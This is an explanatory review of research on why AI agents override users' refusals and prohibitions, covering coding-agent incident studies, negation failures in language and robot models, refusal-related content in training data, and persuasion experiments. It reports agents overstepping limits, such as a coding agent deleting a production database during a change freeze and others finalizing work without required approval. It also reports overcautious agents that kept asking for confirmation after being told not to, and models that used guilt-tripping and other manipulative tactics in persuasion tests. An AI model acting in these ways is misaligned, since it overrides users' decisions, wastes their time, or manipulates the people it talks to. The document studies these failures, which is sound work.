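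The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible ending, so this figure is not the share of corrections that agents ignored. The logs don't show how the remaining episodes, 90.67% of the total, turned out. The 2.99% is also hard to interpret, because Tang and colleagues looked only for problems that a developer had complained about and would have missed any that the agent fixed before the developer noticed.

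Their more relevant result is that the agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes. Some agents marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required, even after repeated objections. Others were too cautious and kept asking for confirmation when the developer had told them not to. The category also includes ignored requests to do something, such as reuse an existing to-do list, so not every case is an override. The 38.33% is also a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents obeyed.

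Most episodes only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for instance by finalizing a release without confirmation. From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell while the share involving broken constraints rose. That share may have risen because other mistakes declined faster, rather than because agents became more disobedient.

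Two broader collections of failures from 2026 don't give an override rate either. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, from exceeding the agent's authority to running for hours without progress. Their conservative classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. In a follow-up, the failures that 73 experienced users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, so user reports may miss some of the worst cases.

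Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 types of failure in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. One of their examples is a clear breach of a standing prohibition. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. Incidents like this may belong under "boundary violation", but that type also covers cases where users hadn't understood what the agent could access. All 12 types occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent worked mostly alone, but the two settings differed in what people could still do about a failure. A journalist whose chatbot declared its love for him could close the window, whereas Replit's customer learned of the deletion after it had happened.

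### Lost instructions and system prompts

Lost context probably explains the start of Yue's case, but it doesn't seem to be the usual cause. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of their episodes to it. Most of their sessions were short, with a median of three user messages in code editors and five in Claude Code, so few probably needed compaction. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 19.7% of runs in the harness that never compacted the conversation, compared with 18.1% and 19.6% in the other two. These results are weak evidence about jobs that last for hours, where an instruction is more likely to be lost in a summary.

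The passage about not asking questions that elliotmilco found in Claude Code's system prompt also says, "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking," but it tells the agent to stop before destructive actions and real changes of scope. He found it by searching the program file on his computer, and published the command so others could check. The software apparently adds the passage only under some settings, and the agent on his work account denied having it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published or confirmed the wording.

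If the wording is accurate, the prompt would make the agent ask less often, which would give users fewer chances to say no. But the passage doesn't include an instruction to ignore a refusal. It also can't explain bretonium's session, in which the agent did ask and was apparently running in OpenCode, not Claude Code.

Tests of prompts and harnesses give mixed results. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, researchers gave two fairly small models instructions such as "Don't bother the user", and the number of questions they asked changed by at most 0.3 per episode. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 18.9% of runs in Anthropic's harness, which uses a Claude Code prompt, and in about 14% in the other two. GLM 5.3, however, overstepped least in Anthropic's harness. The harness evidently matters, but its effect depends on the model. The harnesses also differ in their tools, so the comparison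 doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

Many coding agents must ask permission before running a risky command, and are designed to look for another way to do the task if the user refuses. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, describes this as often desirable, for example when an agent can finish without opening a sensitive file. But one interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent carry on with another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. The study calls this a potentially severe violation of trust when the user objected to the whole action and not just to one command. The agent would then be overriding a refusal because its designers had interpreted refusals too narrowly.

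Asking for permission more often might not help much. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, people saw a series of permission requests that included one for a clearly dangerous command. They refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which software decides instead, blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic has an interest in its own feature doing well. A check for danger also wouldn't necessarily have stopped Claude from writing a harmless feature that bretonium didn't want.

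One commenter on Hacker News proposed that when a user says no, the software should block all changes until the user lifts the block, instead of passing the no to the model as more text to interpret. Others pointed out that the software would then have to work out which questions are requests for permission and which actions an answer covers, which may again require a language model.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes how existing assistants handle refusals in different ways. In Leon, a model decides whether a reply is a refusal, and the software then stores each refusal as a lasting rule. The model could mistake "maybe later" for a lasting refusal, or fail to count it as a refusal at all. GAIA relies on an instruction in its prompt not to repeat offers that the user has turned down, so a refusal holds only as long as the model follows that instruction.

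Better software would still leave many failures unexplained. Tang and colleagues attributed 36.49% of all their episodes, and 73.68% of the broken constraints, to an agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They used this category when no more specific cause fit, and they could not determine a cause in another 26.85% of episodes. The labels are also uncertain, since two human readers agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. Pretraining could have caused some of these failures, but so could misread negation or rewards for finishing tasks, and chat logs alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

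## Do models misunderstand the word "no"?

Language models do misunderstand negation, and current ones still make errors that no fluent speaker would. But the experiments that found these errors mostly put "not" inside a longer question or instruction, which is different from a person hearing a proposal and answering "no". Three abilities are easy to confuse here:

| Ability | Example | What a competent model does |
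|---|---|---|
| Answering a negated question | "What is not the capital of Spain?" | Names a city other than Madrid |
| Obeying a prohibition | "Describe the capital of France, but don't use the word Paris." | Does the task and leaves the word out |
| Accepting a no in reply | "Shall I book the table?" "No." | Doesn't book the table |

The main experiments test negated questions and prohibitions. None of them includes a user turning down a model's proposal, so any conclusion about refusals drawn from them is an inference.

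### Early findings

Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on sentences such as "A robin is not a ___". BERT mostly filled the blank as if the "not" were missing. The sentences came from a 1983 study of people, whose brain responses also favoured "bird" at first, with or without the "not".

A year later, Kassner and Schütze argued that pretraining alone doesn't teach models enough about negation, according to *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues then added a training objective that penalised BERT for wrong completions of negated sentences, which cut its error rate on one test of negated facts to 4% (*Understanding by Understanding Not*, 2021).

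Making models larger didn't solve the problem. In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), the smallest version of GPT-neo handled negated facts better than the larger ones. Only instruction fine-tuning, a form of post-training, reduced the problem, according to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Jang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models did worse on negated prompts, and that this sometimes got worse as models grew.

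### What is not the capital of Spain?

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that the problem persists in recent models. They tested eight models on pairs of questions that differed only in a negation ("not", "n't", "never" or "by no means"). They asked the two questions separately and looked only at cases where the model had correctly answered the version without the negation.

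In 37% to 71% of those cases, the model gave the same answer to the negated question. For example, it would answer "Madrid" both when asked for the capital of Spain and when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B did worst and Google's Gemma 3-27B did best. Two newer commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, were in between at 52% and 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

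To find out why, Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. These models process text in a stack of layers, where components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones and artificial neurons then transform it. When the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", some heads use the word "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid".

Adding "not" makes the heads that retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain", so the model is less likely to answer "Madrid". It also makes other heads attend more to "the capital of", so the answer is still a city. Some neurons then promote a particular city, such as Paris.

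However, these neurons tend to promote the same few favourite answers regardless of which answer the model is supposed to exclude. If Paris is the favourite, it correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", but it makes "What is not the capital of France?" harder. Models repeated the original answer more often when it was also their favourite.

When the model got the question wrong, the "not" still had an effect, but a weaker one. When Gemma succeeded, one of the heads cut its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9%. When Gemma failed, the same head cut it only from 38% to 17%. Artificially strengthening the effects of negation corrected about 42% of the failures, so in many cases the model had evidently processed the "not", but its effect was too weak to correct the answer.

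The proposed fix trains the model to make a larger change when it is more confident. Before choosing a word, a model gives every possible next token a score. Writing z(x) for the scores after the ordinary question and z(x^neg) for those after the negated one, the training target is

$$\tilde{z}(\beta) = z(x) + \beta\,\big[z(x^{\text{neg}}) - z(x)\big], \qquad \beta \geq 1$$

The part in brackets is the change the negation already causes, and β multiplies it. The researchers raise β until another answer scores higher than the original by a set margin. This margin is larger when the model was more confident in the original. They then train the model to match the resulting scores.

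After this training, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 97% of cases, up from 58%, on the kind of question it had trained on. On five other sets of questions, the figure rose from 47% to 85%, and the model's general abilities barely declined. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers worked about as well by this measure, but the model then relied on a handful of stock answers. Post-training can therefore fix much of this weakness, although nobody has shown that the fix also helps models obey instructions.

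The questions are also strange. Yoon and colleagues checked that they were grammatical but deliberately did not check whether anyone would ask them. A model that answers "Madrid" might be treating the "not" as a typo, so the error rate could be lower for questions people really ask.

Models make a related error when they judge statements about right and wrong. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store".

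Across the dilemmas, four small open models agreed with the "should" statement 24% of the time and with the "should not" statement 23% of the time. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action, so they report that endorsement rose from 24% to 77%. But the small models mostly rejected both statements, which looks more like insensitivity to "not" than approval of robbery. Human readers checked a sample of responses from all 16 models and found that 38% of those counted as endorsements weren't.

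Larger commercial models were mostly more consistent, and reasoning helped. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 changed its position with the wording 57% less than the version without reasoning. Elkins and Chun caution that they did not test whether models obey instructions.

### Correct processing, wrong answer

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published evidence that models can process a negation correctly and still give the wrong answer. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, with and without a negation, such as "An animal that is (not) an amphibian is a ___", and checked which of two answers each model preferred. The models chose correctly for at least 92% of the prompts without a negation but only 45% to 58% of those with one. A typical error was to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a ___" with "bird".

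However, adding the negation moved the models' preferences in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs, but usually not far enough to change the answer.

A model could work out what "not an amphibian" means in two ways. It could start with animals in general and then reduce the signal for amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could build a representation of the whole phrase "not an amphibian" that points directly to mammals and other non-amphibians, which they call construction.

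They found both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Early layers move the "not" to the word it negates, and middle layers carry the combined meaning to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For example, the middle layers promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". They found such constructed meanings in more than 80% of the prompts and signs of suppression in more than 30%.

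The trouble comes from attention heads in later layers, which promote words that tend to occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". The researchers switched these heads off by letting them attend only to the first token and the current one, from a chosen layer through the last.

| Model | Correct on ordinary prompts | Correct on negated prompts | Correct on negated prompts with late attention switched off |
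|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The researchers tried every starting layer, and the last column shows only the best result for each model. Even then, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcuts don't explain all of the errors.

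Yoon and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the correction itself, which they found was often too weak or pointed to the wrong favourite. Both explanations could be right, since the tasks differ. "Not a gas" leaves a few obvious alternatives that a model can represent directly, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities. In both explanations, the "not" usually has some effect inside the model.

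### Forbidden words and forbidden objects

Prohibitions are closer to what people say to agents. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied a very simple one, against using a particular word. He gave one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 prompts that called for a one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", and told it not to use the obvious one.

What mattered most was how likely the model would have been to use the word if nothing had forbidden it. Rana calls this probability semantic pressure, written P₀, and fitted a formula for how often the model broke the rule:

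$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula gives about 5% for a word the model would never have used and about 45% for one it was certain to use. The measured rates were similar, at 5% for the least likely words and 44% for the most likely. Individual prompts varied a lot around these averages.

Naming the forbidden word sometimes made it more likely. The model's most likely response broke the rule on 624 prompts, and the instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of these. It had also raised the probability in 13% of the prompts where the model obeyed. The effect was most typical of failures where the word had been unlikely before the instruction was added. In those cases, the instruction raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) had earlier found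 that telling some models to avoid a word could make them more likely to produce it.

But in most failures the instruction did not backfire. It clearly lowered the word's probability in 40% of failures, though not enough, and made little difference in another 33%. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it did the same in 93% of successes, so this difference in attention doesn't explain the failures. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison and contained other errors, so Rana reran all the experiments.

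The task also required the model to answer in exactly one word, so if it couldn't say "Paris" it had no correct answer to give. Some of the violations may reflect a preference for answering correctly over following the instruction. Telling an agent not to delete a file doesn't usually create that conflict.

Robots can have even more trouble with prohibitions. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. After training only on instructions without prohibitions, one model, π0.5, succeeded at 92.8% of ordinary tasks in simulation. It succeeded at only 2.6% of tasks with instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate", and two other robot models succeeded at 1.1% and 15.4%. With rates this low, the robots may often have reached for the object they were supposed to avoid.

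Adding demonstrations of negated instructions to the training data raised π0.5's success rate on them to 88.6%. The researchers also developed NegaAlign, a method that reached 88.45% without new demonstrations. It adds small layers to the model, which learn to process an instruction like "any food except the chips" in the same way as an instruction to pick up an allowed item, such as the hamburger. On a real robot arm, NegaAlign raised success with negated instructions from 12.4% to 88.8% of 250 trials.

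The researchers also had a separate model rewrite each negated instruction as a positive one before passing it to the robot. Success rose from 2.6% to 55.7%, so much of the difficulty evidently came from the wording. But NegaAlign prepares a robot for a known set of negated instructions, so these results don't show that the robot would understand new ones.

### Does pretraining text cause these errors?

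The robot experiment shows that training data can cause failures with negation, since the robots' training data included almost no negated instructions and the robots improved once some were added. But that data consisted of demonstrations of robot tasks rather than the text that language models learn from.

Negation is common in ordinary text. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites estimates that it occurs in more than 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversations and about 9% in Wikipedia. Large language models have seen many examples of negation, so rarity is a poor explanation for their errors with it.

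Rarity is a better explanation for models that match images with captions, because captions describe what is in a picture and seldom what is missing. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation in only 0.70% of 414 million captions, and the negation often had nothing to do with the image. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, was only 60.8% accurate at distinguishing pairs such as a picture of someone with glasses on and a picture of someone without them. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

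Further training on 229,000 captions, many of which described what was absent, raised one version of CLIP from 67% to 80% on a test of whether an object was present. Data may not be the only cause of the problem, even for CLIP. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also attributes it to CLIP's design, which compresses a whole caption into a single list of numbers.

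How often a negation changes what comes next may matter more for language models. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined eight popular datasets for training and testing language understanding, and found that one could often ignore the negations and still get the right answer. If pretraining text is similar, a model could predict most of it fairly well from which words occur together, and learning exactly what "not" does would do less to improve its predictions. This is a guess, because the datasets were not pretraining text.

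Zhou and colleagues have more direct evidence that the shortcuts begin in pretraining. They tested saved copies of the open model OLMo2 from different points in pretraining. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off, although the model was already reacting to negation near the start. Post-training hadn't happened yet, so it can't have caused this pattern. The result doesn't show which texts were responsible.

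The form of the negation also matters. Tan and Blanco gave BERT extra training to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. BERT's accuracy on a test of negation rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when it was trained to predict negations that were part of a word, as in "uncomfortable", but only to 48.3% when they were single words such as "not". The gains are small, and BERT was never given the negated sentences themselves, so this is weak evidence about what it would learn from ordinary text. An earlier study with a similar approach, *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), found that examples of adding a negation helped more than examples of removing one.

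These experiments gave models extra training or examined them partway through pretraining. None trained a new language model from scratch on text altered to contain more or less negation. They make it plausible that pretraining causes some errors with negation through word associations, but that is different from learning that a refusal doesn't count.

### From "not" to "no"

A one-word "no" is easier to interpret than the questions in these tests. To say what is not the capital of Spain, a model has to work out what the "not" applies to, reject its strongest answer and find another. If it asks "Shall I book the table?" and the user says "No", it only has to leave the table unbooked. "No" is sometimes a child's first word, according to *Developmental Negation Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2022), though what is easy for a child isn't necessarily easy for a model. The high error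 rates on negated questions are therefore no reason to expect models to misread a plain "no" nearly as often.

A plain "no" can also be hard to interpret because its meaning depends on the question. In reply to "Do you mind if I go ahead?" it gives permission, and in reply to "Shall I wait?" it tells the model to act. The coding agent that went ahead after a "no" had registered the word but interpreted it as an objection to being asked. These experiments don't measure that kind of misunderstanding. They also can't explain why a model would carry on after an indirect refusal such as "I have a boyfriend", which contains no negation.

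Trouble with negation is a better explanation for ignored prohibitions. "Never change code without my approval" contains two negative words, "never" and "without", and names the action it forbids. The agent also has to keep applying it while doing other work. In Rana's experiment, an instruction failed more often when the model was strongly inclined to do the forbidden thing, and an agent that has just written a plan may be strongly inclined to carry it out. Some of the broken constraints in real coding sessions could be failures of this kind. But Rana tested a small model that had to answer in one word. Agents often reason before they act, and in Elkins and Chun's test, reasoning made a model more consistent.

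His results also suggest how pretraining could weaken a prohibition without teaching a model anything about consent. The model tends to say "Paris" largely because "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" in its training text. If training text similarly makes some action the expected next step, an instruction not to take it must counteract a stronger tendency. Training text might weaken a refusal in the same way if the people in it usually continue after being refused.

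Researchers could test how much negation contributes by having an agent propose the same change many times and varying only the user's reply. The reply might be "No", "Don't make that change" or "Leave the file as it is". If the agent obeyed the positive wording much more often, negation would be part of the problem.

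## What do fiction and persuasion dialogue show happening after a refusal?

Some romance novels, pick-up forums and persuasion dialogues show people persisting after a refusal, sometimes until the other person agrees. Training data has included romance and fan fiction. But nobody appears to have counted how often people in pretraining text persist after a refusal, how often the other person then agrees, or how often the text condemns the persistence. The closest studies use small samples, and two of them suggest that firm refusals usually aren't reversed.

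### Novels and fan fiction in training data

The clearest evidence that models train on romance comes from BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published books from the website Smashwords. Google used it to train BERT, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the original files and found that romance was the largest genre, at 26.1% of the books. By comparison, romance made up 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021, although that list left out adult erotica, which the site hides by default.

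Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were unique, and a few appeared five times. One romance had the tags "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent warn that a model trained on many similar books could reproduce harmful gender stereotypes, but they did not study what the characters do when someone refuses.

BookCorpus is also small by current standards. It has about 985 million words, whereas training collections typically run from 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Most models now train largely on Common Crawl, an archive of more than 300 billion web pages. But the most popular training datasets have included substantial collections of novels since the first GPT, according to Roland and So's *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026). Engineers commonly believe that fiction covers every kind of social situation,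 but Roland and So say this belief is mostly unexamined.

Fan fiction, which amateurs write about characters from existing books, films and games, reached the training data through Common Crawl. The largest known source is Archive of Our Own (AO3), which hosts over 15 million works (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *FICSIM*). In December 2022 the site asked Common Crawl to stop copying its pages, but could not remove stories from existing datasets (Organization for Transformative Works, *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*). In April 2025 fans learned that someone had copied the archive again and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data (Fanlore, *2025 Unauthorised AO3 Scraping for AI Model Training via Huggingface*).

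*The Pile* (2021), a large open training dataset, excludes fan fiction and Literotica, a site for erotic stories. Its developers considered both but dropped fan fiction because other sources were easier to obtain. Literotica would then have been their only short fiction, which they thought would bias the models. They did include a newer version of BookCorpus, in which 18.0% of the books were romances. Other training sets are proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much romance or fan fiction most current models were trained on.

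### How romance novels treat a no

The plot that best fits the hypothesis is forced seduction, in which the hero ignores the heroine's refusal and the story treats it as a sign that she wants him. *Female Agency Encoding and Linguistic Expressions of Consent in Historical Romance Fiction* (Neconesnic and Morărașu, 2024) reviews the research on this plot. Philadelphoff-Puren argued in 2005 that such stories encourage people to interpret a woman's no as a yes. Toscano interpreted rape in romance novels as a parody of the violence of falling in love.

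However, a third scholar, Dugger, wrote in 2014 that this plot was outmoded and that rapist heroes had lost their popularity over the previous decades. Smashwords opened in 2008, so many of the romances in BookCorpus probably date from after the decline began. Self-published authors may not have followed the trend, though, and nobody appears to have checked whether they did.

Neconesnic and Morărașu built a collection of 200 historical romances published this century, totaling about 18 million tokens. The hero usually makes the first move and controls the pace of the courtship, while the heroine receives his attention. In some stories about marriages of convenience, she pursues him or proposes. They searched the novels for expressions of consent, including gestures such as nodding or pulling the partner closer.

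Neconesnic and Morărașu say it is harder to identify who initiates sex by searching 18 million tokens with software than by reading scenes individually, as an earlier study did with 46 sex scenes from 20 novels. Finding characters who refuse and later agree would raise the same problem, because a list of common words doesn't show who changed their mind or why.

The amount of spoken consent in a story can also be a misleading measure of whether its characters respect refusals. *Exploring Consent* (Hernandez, 2024), a master's paper, compared contemporary romance with dark romance, a subgenre that departs from the usual sexual conventions, and found more spoken consent in the dark romances. Characters in a contemporary romance may be willing without saying so, and a story with frequent spoken consent may still include a refusal that someone ignores.

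Refusals are often unspoken too. *A Content Analysis of Sexual Consent and Refusal Communication in Mainstream Films* (2019) found that characters in 50 popular films from 2013 mostly expressed both consent and refusal nonverbally or implicitly. If a character refuses by turning away, the subtitles won't record it, and a model trained on them may learn only that the other character carried on. In everyday conversation, people tend to accept an offer at once but refuse it with delays, hedges and thanks, according to *Although Her Words Said No, Her Actions Spoke Otherwise*, so counting the word "no" would miss many refusals in dialogue as well.

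### Warnings and condemnation

Many stories also come with a label. According to *Trigger Warnings* (2022), authors on AO3 can add a standard warning for rape or non-consensual sex, state that no standard warning applies, or choose not to say. They can also add their own tags. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a corpus of a million fan works whose makers sorted 41 million tags into 36 categories of warning.

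Authors can warn readers about a story's content without condemning it. Readers also use AO3's tags to find the scenes they want, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out, so the same tag can put off one reader and attract another. Counting warnings could show how many authors thought their story contained non-consensual sex, but not whether they portrayed it as wrong.

The warning may also be far from the scene. Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024), in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, note that writers usually label a whole document without marking the passage that prompted the label. Developers often split long texts into pieces for training, so a model may see the scene without its warning. Even a nearby warning may not help much. In the *Negation Neglect* experiments, models learned to treat false claims as true despite repeated warnings in the same documents.

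Other text states directly that people should respect a refusal. *Shifting the Blame* traces this "no means no" standard to the 1980s and 1990s. The later "yes means yes" standard requires clear and voluntary agreement, so silence isn't enough. Campaigns, laws, advice columns and news reports discuss these standards, and a web crawl would pick up many of these texts.

Neconesnic and Morărașu report that some romance authors make a point of having the heroine say yes repeatedly during sex. They also cite the scholar Roach, who argues that erotic fiction can show readers what consent looks like. In *Consent capital*, Niebling (2025) describes how reading and writing romantasy, a popular mix of romance and fantasy, has become a place for political debate. Discussions of a domineering hero in a model's training data may therefore include criticism of him as well as admiration. Nobody appears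 to have measured which is more common.

### What people do when someone resists persuasion

Researchers have studied resistance more closely in persuasion dialogues. In PersuasionForGood, one online worker was asked to persuade another to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The other worker didn't know a request was coming. In CraigslistBargain, one person played a buyer and the other a seller, each with a target price. Both datasets contain unscripted conversations.

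*RESPER* (Dutt, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) labelled 530 of the donation conversations and 800 of the bargaining ones, and identified seven ways of resisting. The table gives the share of each side's messages that used them.

| Way of resisting | Example from the donation task | People asked to donate | Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | What share goes to the children? | 7.19% | 18.27% | 0.38% |
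| Personal choice | Prefers to volunteer time | 2.52% | 9.43% | 8.49% |
| Counter-argument | Others are richer | 2.28% | 3.74% | 6.06% |
| Attacking the source | Doubts the money will reach the right place | 2.16% | 7.61% | 0.44% |
| Hesitance | Needs to wait for a pay cheque | 1.76% | 15.78% | 9.14% |
| Self-pity | Has children of their own | 1.58% | 4.66% | 0.34% |
| Self-assertion | "Not today", with no reason | 0.94% | 2.20% | 5.05% |
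| None of these | – | 81.56% | 38.30% | 70.09% |

Asking for information counts as resistance only in the donation task, since a buyer naturally wants to know about the goods.

Flat refusals were rare. The donation conversations averaged about 36 messages, so if each side wrote half of them, the labelled set contains only about 90 flat refusals. That is too few to teach a large model much, even if it saw all of them.

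In one of the donation conversations, the persuader keeps arguing for the charity after softer resistance. The person being asked says they would like to know more about the charity, which Dutt and colleagues label as asking for information. Later the person thanks the persuader and promises to check it out, which counts as hesitance. The persuader replies that the charity also promotes children's rights and provides relief.

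The person then asks where a donation would go, and whether it would go straight to the organisation. The persuader says it would, and that it could help many children. The person attacks the source, objecting that some organisations don't divide their money properly. The persuader answers that this charity does, and that outside groups have checked it. The person says they will certainly consider it, a reply that Dutt and colleagues don't label as resistance.

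Nobody says no here, and the person's questions invite more information. But the promise to check something out could be a polite refusal. If it was, the persuader continued after it, using facts rather than threats or guilt. The promise to consider it could also be a polite refusal, in which case the labels leave out some of the resistance.

In bargaining, people expect the other side to keep negotiating after a refusal. In one labelled example, a buyer offers $56 for a phone. The seller asks for $65 and offers to deliver it, the buyer says $60 is about all they have, and the seller agrees. Both people turn down a price by naming a new one, but both came to haggle. A model could correctly learn from this that a rejected price often leads to another offer, but it would be wrong to apply that lesson to someone who has turned down sex or ended a conversation.

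Dutt and colleagues also tested which kinds of resistance went with a refusal to donate. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor. Self-assertion had the largest coefficient, 0.843. If they entered the number of flat refusals as a simple count, each additional one multiplied the odds of not donating by

$$e^{0.843} \approx 2.3$$

In this dataset, people who flatly refused were less likely to donate, and persuaders did not usually turn a firm refusal into a yes. This result is only a correlation, and people who refused flatly may have been the hardest to persuade from the beginning.

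### How many of these dialogues end in agreement

GPT-4 wrote all the dialogues in DailyPersuasion, a newer dataset. It worked in several stages, planning the persuader's strategy and the reasoning behind each turn. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) compares the dataset with PersuasionForGood. The GPT-4 dialogues usually have about 10 turns and go straight to persuasion, while the people in PersuasionForGood make small talk, build up to the request and say goodbye.

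Jaipersaud and colleagues say that persuasion mostly succeeds in both datasets, but they don't give the exact share of dialogues that ended in agreement. They had a model write extra failed dialogues to test their methods on a more balanced set. CraigslistBargain doesn't fit this comparison well, because Dutt and colleagues define a seller's success by the price, not by whether the two sides reached a deal.

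Even an exact share wouldn't show how often people agreed after refusing. Dutt and colleagues found several donation conversations in which the person was glad to give and never resisted. A fair count would include only people who had refused first.

The two datasets also differ in when the persuasion happens. The signs of success or failure are clearest around the middle of the human conversations, but in the last one or two turns of the GPT-4 dialogues. GPT-4 may treat a persuasion story as complete when the other person gives in. If so, DailyPersuasion is better evidence of how models depict persuasion than of how people behave.

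Failed attempts could also be long. In one that Jaipersaud and colleagues examined, the person said between the second and fifth turns that they were unwilling to donate, and the conversation stayed argumentative for most of the remaining turns. In another, the person said they couldn't see themselves donating and chose their own charities, and the conversation ended with good wishes but no donation.

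### Advice about overcoming a no

These datasets are too small to have much effect on pretraining. The labelled donation and bargaining conversations contain about 350,000 tokens, less than two millionths of a 200-billion-token collection. If models learned persistence from text about persuasion, they more likely learned it from sales manuals, negotiation guides and advice pages on the web. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how often such text contains advice to press on after a refusal, or of how much of it is in any training set.

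The closest evidence is a study of pick-up artists, men who share techniques for seducing women. Scotto di Carlo (2023), in *No Does Not Always Mean No*, collected 112 posts by about 98 users of two open forums, written between April 2017 and April 2022. In each post, a man described a date using the phrase "last minute resistance" or its abbreviation, the forums' name for a woman's refusal of sex. One instructor listed five reasons for such resistance, including that she is testing the man or needs more time, but not that she simply doesn't want to have sex.

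Every date ended in sex when the men reported little or no resistance, compared with 23.2% when they reported strong resistance and 16.6% when they reported repeated resistance. So even though these men set out to overcome refusals, most of the dates on which they reported strong resistance did not end in sex. The men may have exaggerated their successes or left out dates that went badly, and some of the sex they describe may have been assault.

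But the men still describe refusals as a problem, an obstacle or a war, and when an attempt fails they often say that the woman wasn't worth the effort. A model trained on these posts could learn that pressing on usually fails, but also learn to talk about a refusal as something to defeat. Scotto di Carlo's sample is tiny and extreme, so it can't show how common this attitude is across the web.

### When a model has to persuade someone who refuses

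Researchers have also had models try to persuade simulated people who keep saying no. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as persuaders, usually with GPT-4o playing the person to persuade. That second model had to mark its reply to each request as an acceptance or a rejection. The conversation continued after a rejection and ended only when the model accepted or the turn limit was reached. The default limit was 15 turns because later messages were mostly repetitive.

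The researchers wrote 472 harmful tasks, such as scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined most of the harmful tasks, but when it accepted one, it used manipulative tactics more than most of the other models did. Another copy of the same model scored each of 15 tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and its judgments were 92.6% accurate according to human checks.

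Models manipulated people in the neutral tasks too, especially when given a description of the person's weaknesses. With that description, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. Pressure to succeed, such as a deadline or a penalty, raised GPT-4o's average score on neutral tasks from 0.24 to 0.29. The increase was largest, from 0.22 to 0.32, with people who avoid conflict and may find it hardest to repeat a refusal.

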